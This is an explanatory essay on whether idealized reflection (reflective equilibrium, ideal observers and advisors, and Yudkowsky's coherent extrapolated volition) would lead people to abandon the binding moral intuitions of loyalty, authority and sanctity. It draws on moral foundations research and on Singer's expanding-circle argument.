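# Whether idealized reflection would discard loyalty, authority and sanctity as moral values

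## What binding moral intuitions are, and what it means to discard them

Many accounts of ethics tie what is right or good to idealized reflection, which is imagined thinking with full information, consistency, enough time and freedom from distortion. The British moralists of the eighteenth century held an early version. As Prinz (2007) summarizes their view in *Is Morality Innate?*, an action is right if people would, under idealized conditions, feel approval towards those who do it, and wrong if they would feel disapproval. Reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting particular judgments and general principles until they fit together, is a related idea. Another is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence act on the wishes people would agree on if they knew more and thought better.

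These accounts leave open which values a person would hold after reflection. Loyalty to one's group, respect for authority and a sense of the sacred are the contested cases. Very many people treat them as part of morality, but some philosophers and psychologists expect a patient, well-informed, consistent thinker to drop them. Critics suspect that this imagined thinker is assumed to hold liberal values from the start.

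### The five foundations

The usual vocabulary for this dispute comes from moral foundations theory, the view that human morality draws on several evolved kinds of intuition. The theory grew out of the criticism that psychologists had defined morality too narrowly. Lawrence Kohlberg, who founded modern moral psychology, treated moral development as a growing understanding of justice, and his student Elliot Turiel defined the moral domain as judgments about justice, rights and welfare. The anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues later interviewed people in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar who regarded rules about food, clothing and sex roles as universal moral obligations, although most of those rules were only customs by Turiel's definition.

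In 2004 the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph searched lists of virtues from many cultures for those with a plausible evolutionary explanation. They found four clusters and suggested a fifth, loyalty, in a footnote. *When Morality Opposes Justice* (Haidt and Graham, 2007) sets out all five. Care comes from a mother's sensitivity to the suffering of her offspring, which in humans extends to strangers and animals. Fairness comes from cooperation between unrelated individuals, with anger at cheats and gratitude for favours returned. Loyalty comes from life in small bands, where people benefited from trusting fellow members, watching outsiders and despising traitors. Authority comes from life in ranked groups, though human rank relies more on prestige and willing deference than on force. It also binds superiors, so a leader who exploits followers violates it. Sanctity, which many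 papers call purity, starts from disgust, which protects the body from disease, and in many cultures extends to conduct that seems to degrade the soul.

"Innate" here means only that genes give the moral mind an initial structure, which experience then revises, so a culture may build a great deal on one foundation and very little on another. A foundation is a readiness to find certain stories and practices compelling, not a value or virtue itself.

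Loyalty, authority and sanctity are the binding intuitions, which tie people into groups, roles and shared practices. Care and fairness are the individualizing intuitions, which protect individuals. *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) describes both sets as ways to hold selfishness in check. The individualizing intuitions do this by teaching people to respect each other's rights, and the binding intuitions do it by strengthening groups and institutions and giving each person duties within them.

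### How researchers measure them

Graham and colleagues compared liberals and conservatives by four methods. In the first study, 1,613 adults rated how relevant 15 considerations were when they decided whether something was right or wrong, such as whether someone suffered emotionally or betrayed their group. In the second, 2,212 Americans also rated how much they agreed with concrete statements, such as that a soldier should obey an order he disagrees with because that is his duty. More conservative participants scored higher on the three binding foundations and lower on care and fairness. The gap was much wider for concrete statements about loyalty than for abstract ratings of its relevance.

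In the third study, several thousand visitors to a website said how much money they would need to do various things in secret, from sticking a pin into a child's palm to burning their country's flag, on a scale from "I'd do it for free" to never for any sum. Conservatives required much more money for the binding items. They also required very slightly more for the care and fairness items once the analysis controlled for age, gender, education and church attendance, which conflicts with the first two studies. Graham and colleagues attribute this to a general conservative reluctance to trade moral rules for gain. The last study compared 69 sermons from Unitarian churches with 34 from Southern Baptist ones. The Unitarians used more words about groups and community, so a plain word count would have scored them as more loyal, but in context many of those passages praised independence from the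 group.

The samples were volunteers, mostly recruited online, and some of the scales were not very reliable. The three authority items in the first study, for example, correlated only weakly with one another. Still, four quite different methods gave similar results on loyalty, authority and sanctity. Liberals on average gave these binding concerns some weight, but much less than care and fairness, while strong conservatives gave all five about equal weight.

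Graham and several co-workers turned these items into the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, published in 2011 and now the most used measure. Half of its 30 items are relevance ratings and half are statements. Atari, Haidt and colleagues rebuilt it in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), using data from 25 populations. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, which describes most people psychologists study.) They dropped the relevance ratings, wrote 36 new statements, and split fairness in two: equality, the intuition that people should end up with the same, and proportionality, the intuition that rewards should match contribution. Across 19 nations, care and equality were associated with the political left, and proportionality, loyalty, authority and sanctity with the right. So the older finding about binding intuitions held up, but the claim that conservatives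 care less about fairness held only for fairness as equality.

Two results from Atari and colleagues complicate the idea of discarding the binding intuitions as a set. First, the foundations form two clusters in American data, roughly the individualizing and the binding, but they formed a single cluster in 16 of the 19 nations studied. Only Ireland, New Zealand and Peru had two, and Peru's did not follow the usual division. This suggests that the sharp division between the two sets is partly American, although the clusters show only which endorsements go together across people, not whether one person who gave up loyalty would also lose some care. Second, sanctity scores rise more steeply with cultural distance from the United States than those of any other foundation, but sanctity is also the only one of the six whose items failed the test for comparing national averages, because people in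 different countries answered some of them in different ways. The item about treating the body as a temple contributed most to the failure.

### A father, a flag and a dog

A son who insults his elderly father to his face offends against authority. A citizen who cuts up the national flag and cleans the toilet with it offends against loyalty, and a family that eats its dead pet offends against sanctity. The flag and pet examples come from an experiment.

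In *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) used stories about acts meant to feel wrong but hurt nobody. In one, a woman clearing out a closet finds an old flag she no longer wants and uses it for rags in the bathroom. In another, a car kills a family's dog outside their house, and the family, having heard that dog meat is delicious, cooks and eats it. The researchers interviewed 360 adults and children, richer and poorer, in Philadelphia and in the Brazilian cities of Porto Alegre and Recife. They asked each person whether anyone was hurt, whether seeing the act would bother them, whether someone should stop or punish the person who did it, and whether the act would be acceptable in a country where everyone did it.

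None of the students at an elite Philadelphia university wanted the woman with the flag stopped or punished, but half of the poorer Philadelphia adults did, as did 63 percent of the poorer adults in Recife. The figures for the dog case were 10 percent of the students, 80 percent of the poorer Philadelphians and 57 percent of the poorer Recifeans. To check whether the poorer groups saw some hidden harm, perhaps to the family's health, Haidt and colleagues kept only the answers of people who had called an act both harmless and offensive. The difference between the classes remained, and in Philadelphia it grew. The study shows that people condemn acts in which they see no victim. But each group had 30 adults, and the groups differed in race and religion as well as income, so we cannot tell which part of a person's background explains the difference.

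The son who insults his father is a harder example to separate from care. An insulted father suffers, so care alone is enough to condemn the act. Authority adds the sense that insulting one's father is worse than insulting a stranger of the same age who minds just as much. Haidt and colleagues described a son who breaks a promise to his dying mother to visit her grave. The closest item to an insult, cursing one's parents to their face, is on the 2009 list of acts that Graham and colleagues asked people to price. Another item on that list, slapping your father with his permission in a comedy skit, comes close to isolating what authority adds.

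### Four fates of an intuition

"Discard" can cover several outcomes. A person who reflects long and carefully on the case of the flag, the father or the dog might reach any of four positions.

She might reject the intuition and conclude that the act gives no moral reason for complaint. Rejecting it need not remove the feeling. The Philadelphia students said that about two thirds of the acts in the study would bother them to witness, but they wanted the actor stopped or punished in only about a fifth of cases. These answers show that people can feel revulsion at an act without condemning it. The study did not follow the students over time, so it cannot show that they once held the moral view and gave it up.

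She might give the intuition less weight, so that using the flag as a rag is still a small wrong but a modest reason can outweigh it. The price list measures this change better than a questionnaire does, because someone who would burn the flag for free has no objection left, someone who wants ten thousand dollars has some, and someone who refuses any sum treats the flag as sacred.

After reflection, a person might keep a binding intuition only because it serves other values. Haidt and Graham quote conservative writers who treat an institution's long survival as evidence that it meets some human need, even one that nobody can name. Haidt and Graham call such defences "ultimately utilitarian". On this view, a son should honour his father because families in which sons do so look after their old people. If a pension scheme looked after them equally well, sons could stop honouring their fathers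 and nothing would be lost. Someone who thinks something would still be lost holds the intuition in its own right.

Or she might keep it but apply it to something else. She could come to feel that a forest, rather than the flag, must not be defiled, or her loyalty could move from a nation to a profession or a cause. Graham and colleagues allow that liberals may care more than conservatives about some kinds of purity, and one sanctity item in the revised questionnaire concerns a preference for natural medicines over chemically identical manufactured ones.

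Questionnaire scores don't distinguish between these outcomes. A woman who has transferred her loyalty from her country to a movement will give a low rating to the statement that children should learn loyalty to their country, just as she would if she had stopped caring about loyalty. Conversely, someone who values tradition purely as a tool can wholeheartedly agree with one of the revised authority items, that most traditions serve a valuable function in keeping society orderly. A fall in binding scores, whether after an hour's thought or over a century, therefore doesn't show which of the four has happened.

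### Prediction and evaluation

The claim that an intuition would fade under idealized reflection is a prediction about what certain people would think after a certain process. Experiments that make people think harder can provide evidence for or against it, and so can history. Whether the intuition *should* fade, and whether its fading would count against it, are evaluative questions.

A prediction about how people's moral judgment will develop is easily confused with an evaluation of that development. On Kohlberg's account, as Haidt and Graham describe it, children may at first defer to what authority figures say (his stage 4). With enough practice in taking other people's perspectives, and exposure to democratic institutions, they come to judge customs by how far those customs achieve justice (stage 5). The claim that people with such an upbringing move from stage 4 to stage 5 is a prediction.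 Calling stage 5 *higher* is an evaluation, which cannot be established by counting the adolescents who reach it.

The fact that an intuition would fade under ideal reflection shows that it deserves to fade only if we add a premise, that ideal reflection removes an intuition only when something is wrong with it. Suppose that after a year of thought our citizen no longer minds what happens to the flag. She may have found that her reverence rested on a false story about her country's past, in which case its loss counts against it. But she may also have lost it without discovering a mistake. She may have been unable to put her reasons into words, under a procedure that counted only reasons she could state. Or a year alone with the question may have kept her from the parades and funerals where she had learned the feeling.

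The view that Prinz summarizes closes this gap by definition. If "right" means what people would approve under ideal conditions, the evaluation follows directly from the prediction. The dispute is then about which conditions are ideal. A defender of filial duty will reply that a process which left a son indifferent to his father's humiliation was not ideal, and an opponent will call that rigging the test. Both need grounds for their choice of conditions other than the result they hope for. A value's survival proves no more than its fading would, since contempt for outsiders might also survive long reflection, and few people would count that in its favour.

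The main positions differ on what binding moral intuitions are and on what it means to discard them. Those who believe in an expanding moral circle hold that reflection extends concern from kin and group to all persons and sentient beings, and that people are right to lose binding intuitions that obstruct this. Critics of disgust argue that sanctity intuitions come from a defence against infection, which has no connection with moral truth, so a reflective person would stop trusting them. Communitarian philosophers object that idealized reflection imagines a reasoner who has already stepped outside family, nation and faith, which settles the result in advance. Traditionalists hold that customs contain knowledge nobody can fully state, and that demanding stated reasons destroys it. Confucian thinkers, and many religious ones, teach that people who cultivate their judgment properly come to feel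 reverence and filial duty more deeply. Others expect loyalty and sanctity to survive because people will apply them to new things.

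## Three procedures for idealizing a person's values

Philosophers have described ideal reflection in three main ways: reflective equilibrium, coherent extrapolated volition, and ideal observer or advisor theories. The last of these take as their standard the verdict of an imagined better judge or a better-informed version of the person herself. Intuitions about loyalty, authority and sanctity can be discarded under all three, but at different steps, and in one case before reflection starts.

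### Reflective equilibrium

In reflective equilibrium, a person starts from her moral judgments, looks for principles that would account for them, and changes either the judgment or the principle where the two conflict. She reaches equilibrium when no conflicts remain. John Rawls made this method famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and Norman Daniels developed it.

Rawls admitted only "considered" judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person makes these when she has the ability, opportunity and desire to judge correctly: she is reasonably well informed, is not scared or upset, and does not stand to gain or lose from her answer. Rawls also let her discard judgments in which she has little confidence.

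Even these harmless-looking rules can discard a binding intuition. Someone who sees her neighbour clean a toilet with the flag may judge the act wrong mostly because it upsets her. If her judgment counts only after the feeling has passed, she may have little left to report. The confidence rule can work for or against binding intuitions. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz objected that low confidence in a judgment gives us reason to expect that we will abandon it later, but no reason to exclude it at the start. The encyclopedia gives the example of a person on the far right who feels a faint pull towards equality and would lose it before any argument could strengthen it. A secular liberal would likewise lose a faint sense that one shouldn't eat the family dog.

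Some philosophers want a stricter test that admits only justified beliefs. Gerald Gaus approvingly quotes the advice that a rational person drops a belief after searching in vain for evidence. Sanctity would do badly under that rule, because someone who sees no victim in an act may have no evidence that it is wrong except the judgment itself. Most defenders of reflective equilibrium reject the rule because reflection is supposed to help settle what counts as justification. T. M. Scanlon holds that under this method no class of considered judgments may be left out. If he is right, reflective equilibrium cannot exclude loyalty, authority and sanctity in advance.

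The next step depends on whether the equilibrium is narrow or wide. In narrow equilibrium, a person finds principles that systematize the judgments she already has, with only small corrections. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* (Knight, 2006) compares the result to a grammar, which describes what a speaker can already do. A devout villager would end up with a tidier version of her village's morality. In wide equilibrium, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about psychology, society and the nature of persons. Any of her judgments may change. Ideally she would consider every principle and argument, though Rawls doubted that anyone could.

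Suppose she considers the principle that an act is wrong only if it hurts someone or treats them unfairly. It accounts for nearly all her judgments about theft and violence, but not her judgment about the flag. She may reject the principle for that reason, or keep it and stop minding about the flag. The method doesn't determine which she should do. She may also give up the judgment because of a background theory, if she comes to believe that the feeling behind it evolved for some purpose unrelated to morality.

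Daniels added the condition that a background theory must rest partly on other judgments, so that people cannot support their principles with theories they hold only for the sake of those principles. A patriot cannot defend respect for flags with a theory that nations have dignity if her only reason to believe the theory is that burning flags seems wrong. Likewise, her critic cannot use the view that people owe nothing they did not agree to as an independent argument against filial duty if he holds that view only because he dislikes filial duty.

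Critics have long complained that reflective equilibrium is too conservative. Richard Brandt argued that the strength of a person's initial belief is no reason to think it credible, so she might end up with a coherent fiction. On this view, the method protects whatever beliefs her upbringing gave her. *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium* (Millgram 2014) cites a suggestion that philosophers moved from the narrow to the wide version to head off this complaint. The move partly answers it. Rawls called even firm convictions "provisional fixed points", and Michael DePaul defends a radical version in which a person might convert to the worldview of Marx or Nietzsche. But the method allows such changes without pushing anyone toward them. A traditionalist who hears all the rival arguments and remains unmoved has followed it correctly. Because the result depends largely on where a person starts,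 we can't predict from the method alone that binding intuitions will generally disappear.

### Ideal observers and ideal advisors

Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, discusses theories on which an action is right if and only if an ideal observer would approve of it. Her approval makes the action right, rather than detecting a rightness that was already there. Roderick Firth gave the best-known version in 1952. His observer knows every non-moral fact, imagines all of them vividly, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but is otherwise a normal human being. "Disinterested" means she has no interest in any particular person or group as such. She can want children to be safe, but she cannot want it more for her own. "Dispassionate" means she has no emotions towards particular individuals as such, for example jealousy or personal hatred.

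Firth's observer therefore has no group loyalty by definition, although nobody has shown that loyalty rests on a mistake or fades with thought. Built-in exclusions like this prompt the charge that such procedures are liberal by design.

An impartial and omniscient observer may still approve of loyalty in other people. As Kawall points out, drawing on Cynthia Stark, she could approve when someone favours their own loved ones. She could also accept the principle that everyone should honour their own father, because it refers to no father in particular. But she can't share the patriot's conviction that his country matters more than others simply because it is his.

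Firth's definition settles much less about authority and sanctity. A disinterested person could be revolted by the desecration of anyone's shrine, so the result depends on which reactions a "normal" human being has. Kawall considers a version in which the observer is unimpaired, omniscient and *virtuous*, but then the dispute is about which traits are virtues. If filial piety counts as one, the observer will condemn the insolent son for his insolence as well as his cruelty.

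Kawall argues that we only have to predict an omniscient observer's reactions, just as we can predict how a bat will behave without having echolocation ourselves, and that decent, well-informed people will usually predict correctly. This is persuasive for his example of torture, but much less so for the family that eats its dead dog, where apparently decent people with the same facts already disagree and each side can expect the observer to agree with it.

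Other philosophers replaced the impartial stranger with an improved version of the person herself. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt proposed "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly calls to mind all the relevant available information at the moments when it bears on her desires. The desires that survive are rational. Brandt expected this to weaken desires that depend on false beliefs, that generalize from a few untypical experiences, that exaggerate the value of something the person lacked as a child, or that other people instilled artificially. The last kind threatens binding intuitions, since people learn much of their reverence from parents and ceremonies. But a reverence so deep that no information changes it would count as rational.

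Peter Railton's ideal advisor is a fully informed version of the person who makes no errors of reasoning. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton imagines Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. The advisor starts from Lonnie's own desires and circumstances. If Lonnie loves his country, his advisor will too, unless the love depended on ignorance or bad reasoning.

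That account covers only what is good for Lonnie. For moral rightness, Railton asks what people would rationally approve of if they counted everyone's interests equally, again with full information. Lonnie's patriotism would then be justified only if it served people's interests, and he might keep it only as a means to something else.

Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), also appeals to a fully rational self, who has no relevant false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and has made her desires as coherent and unified as possible. Smith adds that fully rational people would all agree on what to do in any given situation, and that if they would not, there are no reasons of the kind morality requires. He took some encouragement from the way moral argument tends to produce agreement. Applied to binding intuitions, his claim implies that a son has a moral reason to defer to his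 father only if every fully rational person would agree that sons owe their fathers deference.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. In another sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this second want his volition. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the idea to all of humanity, in a formula that Yudkowsky explains clause by clause.

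The first condition is that we "knew more", as Fred would if he knew about box B. The second is that we "thought faster", which also covers thinking better. For example, someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might prefer a simpler way after another week's thought. These two conditions can remove a binding intuition that depends on a false belief or a muddled argument.

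The next condition is that we "were more the people we wished we were". In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact, Fred hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by the plan if he felt less of it. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the murder. This condition could easily lead to a traditional outcome, since a man who wishes he were more patient with his father, or more obedient to God, would become more reverent. It could also weaken feelings linked to sanctity, as when a woman is ashamed of how easily other people's customs disgust her.

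Yudkowsky's procedure also imagines that we had "grown up farther together", because he does not want to extrapolate a person who makes her decisions alone in a padded cell. This partly meets the worry that solitary reflection would cut people off from the ceremonies in which they learn reverence. But he also allows the process to ignore some social influences, such as the most appealing trash television, so it still matters whether a pilgrimage or a military parade counts as part of growing up.

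The superintelligence should act only where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges" and where wishes "cohere rather than interfere". Where the extrapolation diverges, it should leave options open until people have decided. A strong, clear preference of 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one of 60 percent, so coherence isn't decided by majority vote. There is a separate dispute about whose wishes to include.

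Yudkowsky introduces three rough measures of how far to trust the result:

- *Spread* is unpredictability, for instance when chance events would decide what a person ends up wanting.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. A person is muddled if she would not want a banana once she had one, but would complain if she did not get one.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. At short distance she would readily agree. At medium distance she would need long education and argument before it became obvious in retrospect. At long distance she would find it incomprehensible.

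A believer's loss of faith would usually lie at medium distance or beyond. Yudkowsky says that a human friend should not go that far on someone's behalf. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should defer to him. The superintelligence could go further, but Yudkowsky first proposed that distant future selves should find it easier to veto something than to demand it. On that rule, a believer's secular future self might find it much easier to stop her from punishing a blasphemer than to have her shrine removed. But later in the same essay, he moved the rule out of the initial design because it might make early mistakes too hard to undo.

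Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* is a later restatement, from a website that Yudkowsky helped to write. It reduces the individual part of the formula to three changes: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more reflectivity, which means self-knowledge and to some degree self-control. This version has no counterpart to growing up together, and self-control largely replaces the wish to be a better person. Those were the two conditions through which a community's practices and a person's religious ideals entered most directly. But the article explicitly rejects defining progress as movement towards liberal democratic values, because that would presume we already know the destination.

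### Who decides how to extrapolate

Yudkowsky's formula also requires that our wishes be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". The superintelligence would have to find out whether Fred wants a desire included in his volition before working out what that volition recommends. (A final clause, on interpretation, lets the process rewrite or replace itself.)

A devout woman who regards her doubts as temptations might want her faith held fixed and her doubts left out. If the superintelligence consults her before it adds any knowledge, she can protect her faith completely, and everything she learns afterwards will only teach her how to serve it better. Yudkowsky could object that her volition is muddled, as he says of Fred, who refuses even to consider that the diamond is in box B but would be indignant to find box A empty. That objection applies if she would feel cheated on learning that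 her faith was false, because her wish for protection would then conflict with her wish for the truth. It doesn't apply if she would rather keep her faith than be right.

The alternative is to ask a better-informed version of the believer how she wants to be idealized, but making her better informed already idealizes her. Yudkowsky recognizes this circularity and writes that nobody can ask what definition of the made-up word "flongy" you would choose if you were flongier. He proposes giving the person more knowledge and faster thought first, then asking her what wisdom is, making her wiser by her own definition, and repeating. But this order decides the believer's case against her, because it gives her more knowledge before anyone asks whether she wants it.

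Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) argues that every way of choosing the procedure has a similar problem. One could look for a neutral procedure, such as giving people full information. But a being with full information might have a brain the size of a galaxy and values the original person could not understand, and adding requirements such as empathy or calm already involves value judgments. One could use the procedure the person now favours, but then she cannot be wrong about it, and some people favour procedures that lock in their beliefs early. Or one could use the procedure she would favour once idealized, but this is like telling a group that disagrees about voting rules to settle it by the best voting rule. Nor is it enough that she would endorse a procedure after going through it, since brainwashing might produce the same endorsement. Carlsmith concludes that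 our hypothetical selves have authority over us only if we choose to give it to them. If so, no fact about the believer's ideal self can show that her refusal is a mistake, though it may be unwise.

### Three ways to lose an intuition

An intuition can disappear during reflection for three quite different reasons, and they do not count equally against it.

The simplest procedure is to correct a person's false beliefs. Carlsmith imagines Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot made by aliens. Once he finds out, he stops wanting this. The citizen whose reverence for the flag rested on a false story is a similar case. But correcting the story discredits only the reverence that depended on it. Many people still stand for the anthem after learning unflattering facts about their country's past.

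A person may also find that her judgments contradict each other. In another of Carlsmith's examples, Giovanni thinks it wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, permissible to buy a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and sees no morally relevant difference between the two cases. He must give up at least one of these views, but consistency doesn't determine which. Similarly, a man who is outraged when foreigners burn his flag and amused when his friends burn foreign flags could stop being either outraged or amused, so giving up respect for all flags would be his choice rather than a requirement of consistency.

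The remaining cause is discovering where a desire came from. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* describes someone who campaigns against green shoes, supposedly out of goodness of heart. If they saw a printout of their emotions, they would find a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and they would change their mind because they don't want to act on bitterness. This could happen even if they had no false beliefs about shoes and hadn't contradicted themselves about them.

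Binding intuitions are especially vulnerable to this last kind of loss. A man who discovers that his respect for authority is mostly a leftover fear of his father's belt may reject it. But a man who learns that he loves his home town only because he grew up there will probably not be bothered. Carlsmith considers the rule that we should distrust any influence that would have worked whatever its content. He observes that we would then have to distrust attachment to our family and home town, since a child who grew up elsewhere would have become attached to other people and another place. Few people would give up their families on those grounds. So a person who drops a loyalty because its origin was accidental has not found an error in it, unless she is ready to say that her love for her mother is an error for the same reason.

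### The order of the arguments

Even if everyone agreed on a procedure, the result might depend on the order in which a person hears the arguments. Rawls accepted that the course of reflection could affect where someone ends up, and that even one person may have no unique equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order and framing of cases influenced professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Yudkowsky expects that Fred, after years of education, would write a different AI depending on chance events along the way.

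Two copies of the same young woman could learn the same things in a different order and interpret them differently. Suppose one studies the evolution of disgust and then spends a year in a convent, while the other goes to the convent first. The first arrives at the convent already inclined to explain away what the nuns teach her, and the second may read the biology as an account of how people come to perceive holiness. Giving both full information doesn't resolve this difference, because they already have the same information.

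The usual replies help more with deciding how to act than with establishing what is true. A person who knows about order effects can try to correct for them. Scanlon recommends going back to the point where two lines of reflection diverged and asking which step was better. If neither was worse, he accepts that both results may be equally justified. Carlsmith suggests that most orders might lead to similar conclusions, or at least that some outcomes would be rare. Yudkowsky would count the difference between the two women as spread and have the superintelligence leave the matter open. These replies are sensible, but "she would abandon sanctity on reflection" can still be true of one route and false of another. A forecast has to cover most of the reasonable routes, and somebody must first decide which routes are reasonable.

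### The insulted father

Suppose a son calls his elderly father a worthless old fool during a quarrel about money. This is already wrong on grounds of care, so the case tests what idealization does to a further intuition, based on authority, that insulting one's father is worse than insulting a stranger who is equally hurt.

Suppose the son has that intuition and uses reflective equilibrium. He has a stake in his own quarrel, so he should wait until he has calmed down and think about another family's. In narrow equilibrium, he keeps the judgment and adds a principle that children owe their parents special respect. In wide equilibrium, he also considers the rival explanation that insulting his father is worse than insulting a stranger because it is ungrateful to the man who raised him. He can test this by imagining a father who left before his child was born. If insulting that man still seems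 worse than insulting a stranger, gratitude does not explain the judgment, and he has some reason to keep the authority intuition in its own right. If it doesn't seem worse, he will probably replace authority with fairness but treat his own father as before.

Firth's observer has no special feeling for this father, but she might approve of a general rule that children should honour their parents. If she does, the rule applies to every son, including one who has never felt that duty.

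What a Railton-style advisor would want depends partly on the values the person starts with. Suppose one brother reveres his father and the other doesn't. Full information about their father's loneliness might make both sorry to have hurt him. The first brother's advisor would also keep the reverence, unless it rested on a mistake, such as believing that his father gave up a career for the children when he was in fact fired. The second brother's advisor has no reverence to start from. On Smith's view, if the brothers' fully rational selves still disagreed, neither brother would have a moral reason to show their father the extra respect.

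Under CEV, the brother who reveres his father presumably wishes he had kept his temper, so his volition leaves out the insult, as Fred's leaves out the murder. But the superintelligence acts only on wishes that cohere across humanity. Almost everyone would want old men spared pointless cruelty. If people still disagreed about whether fathers deserve more than that, the superintelligence would not enforce either view. Arbital compares such disagreements to differences over pizza toppings, which a friendly AI should leave to each person, even though it should stop people from being killed. Everyone who respects their father could therefore keep that value after idealization without it affecting what the superintelligence does.

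The procedures disagree most sharply about the brother who feels no reverence. Reflective equilibrium leaves him as he is unless an argument persuades him. Firth's observer might hold him to a duty he doesn't feel, but his own advisor would not. Under the 2004 version of CEV, the answer depends on whether he would have come to feel it after growing up longer with other people, which depends heavily on who those people were.

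## The case that reflection widens concern beyond group and tradition

None of these procedures guarantees that loyalty, authority and sanctity would fade, so anyone who predicts that they will needs an argument about what sustained reasoning would lead people to value. The best-known is in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), where the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer argues that moral concern began with kin and tribe, and that consistent reasoning extends it to every being that can suffer.

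### The escalator of reason

Singer starts with social animals whose genes dispose them to help relatives and return favours. A dog can growl at one stranger and wag her tail at another without explaining the difference, but creatures that can talk have to justify what they do. Suppose a member of an early tribe says that she may take other people's nuts but nobody may take hers. The others will ask why, and "because it benefits me" won't persuade them. She needs a reason the whole group could accept, such as that her skill as a warrior entitles her to a bigger share. She may say this only because she is a warrior, but it commits her to giving equally good warriors as much, and to taking less when her own skill declines.

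For a long time people give such reasons only within the customs of their tribe, much as English judges argue from precedent. Then they discover that other peoples have other customs. Singer retells a story from Herodotus in which King Darius of Persia asked some Greeks how much money they would want to eat their dead fathers. They refused at any price. He then asked some Indians, who did eat their dead fathers, how much they would want to burn them, and they were just as horrified. Someone who has heard this story can no longer justify a practice just by calling it customary.

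Singer thinks one principle survives once custom has lost its authority, namely that a decision should give equal weight to the interests of everyone it affects. He tests rival principles, such as the principle that people must honour their fathers, by asking what supports them. If a defender of that principle recommends it because everyone benefits, her real standard is everyone's interests. If she simply wants people to obey it, her wish counts as one preference among many. If she says it is true whatever anyone's interests are, she has to explain what kind of fact this is and how she knows it, which Singer thought in 1981 that nobody had managed to do.

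The last step takes the argument beyond the group. A person who has accepted that her interests don't matter more just because they are hers, or her village's just because it is her village, can't then say that her society's interests matter more because it is her society, since she has already rejected that kind of reason. Singer applies the same argument to species. He extends it only to beings that can feel, because when he imagines himself as a mountain being quarried, he finds "a perfect blank".

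He compares reasoning to an escalator. People who learned to count by cutting notches in a stick did not know that this would lead to square roots and calculus. In the same way, people who first gave each other reasons for sharing nuts did not know that this would lead to concern for foreigners and animals. One of his historical examples is the law of inheritance. France once confiscated the property of foreigners who died there, until the revolutionary assembly abolished this rule in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. The Code Napoléon soon allowed foreigners inheritance rights only if their own countries gave the same rights to French citizens, but France dropped this condition in 1819.

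If Singer is right, reflection would weaken sanctity more than loyalty or authority. A woman who cleans her bathroom with a flag wrongs nobody, because the flag has no interests, although if anyone found out and was upset, their distress would count like any other. Loyalty and authority can survive, but only as rules that serve people's interests.

### Loyalty as a general rule

The demand for general reasons does not exclude loyalty, so the step from village to humanity is less secure than it looks. A patriot can say that everyone should put their own country first, without claiming that his country matters more than others. This rule is as general as the warrior's rule about nuts, and he can consistently recommend it to foreigners. Singer similarly allows that people may have special obligations to their own kin, provided they regard other people's family obligations as equally important.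 He excludes loyalty as a basic principle with his other argument, that a principle with no support from people's interests is only a preference.

In an afterword to the 2011 edition, Singer writes that he no longer thinks this argument succeeds. The claim that one's own interests are no more important than other people's is a moral claim. If moral claims can't be true, this one is only a preference too, and nobody who lacks that preference has a reason to accept it. He also concedes that someone could give her own interests no special weight and still consistently hold that pushing a stranger to his death is always wrong, however many lives it would save. A believer in filial duty could likewise hold that abandoning a parent is always wrong.

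Singer now puts more hope in objective moral truths. His candidates come from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought it self-evident that each person should regard anyone else's good as much as his own. But if some moral principles can be self-evidently true, a traditionalist can propose that children's special duty to their parents is one of them. Singer replies that the strength of an intuition proves little. Thinkers in many times and places have found it obvious that they owed more to people of their own race or religion (Singer 2004). If that did not justify those duties, an equally strong feeling about fellow citizens doesn't justify special duties to them. This is a good reason not to trust loyalty merely because it feels compelling, but it also applies to Sidgwick's axiom, so Singer needs another ground for treating the two differently. He finds it in their origins,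 since evolution easily explains why people favour their own but not why anyone would care about strangers in general.

### A father in a burning building

In one of Singer's examples, a man has arranged dinner with three friends when his father calls to say he is ill in bed. To decide impartially, the man should imagine living each person's life in turn. If his father's disappointment would outweigh his friends' regrets and his own lost pleasure, he should visit his father. Most people would agree with that conclusion. But by this reasoning, the fact that the sick man is his father matters only because it helps explain why a visit means so much to him. If a lonely neighbour would be even more disappointed, the son should visit the neighbour instead.

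The anarchist philosopher William Godwin gave a much harder case in the 1790s. The writer and archbishop Fénelon is trapped in a fire with his valet, who is your father, and you can save only one. Godwin said you should save Fénelon, because his books will bring wisdom and joy to thousands. He asked what "magic" there is in the pronoun "my" that it should overrule impartial truth. After the clergyman Samuel Parr attacked him, Godwin softened his position. He still thought it better to save Fénelon, but added that we would hardly blame a son who saved his father, because filial affection leads to so many good actions.

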